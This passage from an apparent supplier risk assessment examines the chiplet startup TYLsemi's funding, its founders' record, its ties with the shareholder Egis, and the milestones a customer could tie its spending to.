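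TYLsemi would then have to find about $60 million from customers or investors. If each TYL.Forge customer paid $20 million for design work, and TYLsemi kept $5 million after paying the people who did it, it would need 12 such customers, far too many for a company with 60 employees. A large customer could pay TYLsemi in advance to develop a chiplet it wanted, but another funding round seems more likely. Our customer should therefore expect TYLsemi to need more money during the project, and ask how many months TYLsemi's cash will last.

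Production costs far more than design. By the earlier estimates, our customer's wafers and interposers alone would cost about $124 million, nearly three times what TYLsemi raised. Even if TYLsemi ordered them in four equal batches, each would cost $31 million. TYLsemi can't pay for a batch and wait to be repaid, so the customer would have to pay in advance. The customer would be safer paying TSMC and the packaging company directly, or putting the money in an account that TYLsemi can use only for this order.

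The customer can also protect itself in case TYLsemi closes. About 800 wafers would supply all the I/O chiplets it needs, and they would cost $16 million at the same prices. Once the chiplets had passed qualification, the customer could buy them all early and store them. It could also ask for the right to have TSMC make more from the same masks. TYLsemi's licences would have to allow that, because a company that licenses a SerDes circuit to TYLsemi might not let anyone else manufacture it.

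### The founders' record

The best evidence that TYLsemi can deliver is its founders' experience running this kind of business. Their former unit at Alphawave had completed more than 350 tape-outs and shipped over 150 million custom chips, according to its TSMC partner page. Customers returned an average of 25 chips per million, or fewer than 4,000 in total. Companies want this kind of record when they hire a chip designer, and few startups have founders with experience on that scale.

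Much of the record predates the founders, however. It starts in 2003 with Open-Silicon, a predecessor of the unit. Gupta took charge of the unit in 2021, and Bhardwaj joined Alphawave in 2022. If the 350 tape-outs were spread evenly over about 20 years, that is 17 or 18 a year, so the founders probably oversaw dozens. They had an experienced team and a relationship with TSMC that was more than two decades old by the time both went to Qualcomm with Alphawave. At TYLsemi they have to build the team again.

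The founders' experience is mostly in business and operations, so they should know how to negotiate with TSMC, manage packaging companies and spot an unrealistic schedule. Designing a PCIe 7.0 chiplet on 3nm depends more on the engineers they hire, so the vacancies in mid-2026 matter more.

Support from investors who know the industry is also a good sign, since they may have seen detailed plans that TYLsemi hasn't published. But venture investors can afford to lose their money on most companies if a few do very well, and our customer can't spread its risk that way because it is having only one chip made.

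### Egis and Mobius100

Egis, a TYLsemi shareholder and possible customer, could use the chiplets in Mobius100, its Arm-based server processor platform. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reported that Alcor Micro, the Egis subsidiary developing Mobius100, showed an eight-core emulation in October 2025. An emulation uses other hardware to imitate the planned processor.

On 22 October 2026, Egis and the French processor company SiPearl announced cooperation and investment agreements covering Mobius100, according to EconoTimes' *Egis and SiPearl Target 2027 Engineering Samples for M100 CPU* (2026). They expect engineering samples in 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, if development goes well and customers want it. LeMagIT's *Processeur 100% européen* (2026) reports that SiPearl's next processor, Rhea2, will rely largely on the Mobius100 design. TYLsemi's chiplets could therefore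 reach SiPearl's customers too if Egis used them in Mobius100.

The schedule makes it difficult to use TYLsemi's PCIe chiplet in the first version of Mobius100. Going by Gupta's manufacturing estimates, Mobius100 would need to tape out by about June to have samples by the end of 2027. The chiplet won't be available for testing by then, so Egis would have to design its processor around an untested part or wait to use it in a later version. Egis's chairman, Steve Lo, spoke only of using TYLsemi's technology in "future" platforms.

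Egis may not need the PCIe chiplet anyway. MWC Barcelona's *Egis Technology Inc* describes an Egis compute die for AI servers that uses the same Arm platform as Mobius100 and has the group's own UCIe and PCIe circuits built in. Egis Technology also agreed to develop a 7nm I/O die with the South Korean design company ASICLAND, using its own circuits and Alcor's packaging technology. That agreement didn't mention power delivery, so TYL.Power may suit Egis better than TYL.IO.

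Egis also competes with TYLsemi, because it sells chiplet design services much like TYL.Forge, and it could be a supplier too. Its subsidiary InPsytech provides the UCIe circuits in Mobius100, according to Egis Technology, and has demonstrated a version for 3nm, the process TYLsemi plans to use. If TYLsemi licensed that version, some of Egis's investment would return to Egis as licence fees. There is no public evidence of such a deal, but our customer should ask whether one exists.

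An order from Egis would be weaker evidence than one from an unrelated company because Egis is a shareholder. It benefits if a purchase makes its investment look more valuable, so it may buy a part that it wouldn't otherwise choose. An unrelated buyer would have compared TYLsemi's chiplet with the alternatives and decided it was worth the money. Egis could still be useful as a test partner. If a Mobius100 die worked with a TYLsemi chiplet, that would be real evidence of compatibility, provided the two dies didn't use the same UCIe circuit.

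### Milestones to watch

The dates in this table follow TYLsemi's plans where it has published them. The 2028 dates are estimates.

| Milestone | What it would prove | When to expect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tape-out | TYLsemi has finished a design that meets TSMC's layout rules | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Working silicon | The main circuits work in a laboratory | Second half of 2027 |
| Published measurement | Speed, errors or efficiency match the specification | Late 2027 or 2028 |
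| Test with another company's die | The UCIe link works when TYLsemi designed only one end | 2028 |
| Qualification | The chiplet survives heat and long use | 2028 |
| Named order | An outside buyer is willing to commit money | Any time |
| Volume shipment | TYLsemi can manage yield and supply | 2029 or 2030 for customers' processors |

As of early December 2026, TYLsemi doesn't appear to have announced any of these. The PCIe chiplet could tape out as late as June 2027 and still meet the schedule, so the company isn't late, but nothing it has made public since July shows that it is on time.

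Some of these milestones are easier to reach than they sound. Alphawave's 2024 I/O chiplet reached tape-out with no named buyer. "Working silicon" can mean that one lane ran at full speed in a cool laboratory. A useful test would run all 32 lanes at once, at the highest and lowest temperatures and voltages in the specification. For TYL.Power, our customer needs to know the efficiency at several loads, including during the sudden jumps in current that its matrix engine causes.

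Once the chips exist, some of these tests are quick. UCIe allows one error per trillion bits at its top speed. If a lane carries 3 trillion bits without an error, which takes 47 seconds at 64 gigabits per second, engineers can be about 95% confident that it meets that limit. If TYLsemi has working silicon but doesn't publish results like this within a few months, our customer should ask why.

Qualification takes longer and still leaves some uncertainty. A common test uses 77 chips from each of three production lots, 231 in all, and allows no failures. If all 231 pass, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.3% of chips would fail under the same conditions. For our customer's 100,000 packages, that upper limit is about 1,300 failures for each type of chiplet. Only volume shipments would show whether the true rate is closer to the 25 returns per million at the founders' former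 unit.

Our customer can tie its own spending to these milestones. If it starts in January 2027, the expensive layout work on its compute die begins around July. TYLsemi should have taped out the PCIe chiplet by then, and the customer could refuse to start the layout until that happens. The customer would next buy masks for the compute die in early 2028, and it could delay that purchase until it has seen the chiplet exchange data with a UCIe circuit made on the same process node as the die. If TYLsemi were three months late, the customer's chip would be three months late too. But if the customer designed its compute die around a faulty chiplet, it could have to buy another set of masks and lose seven to ten months.
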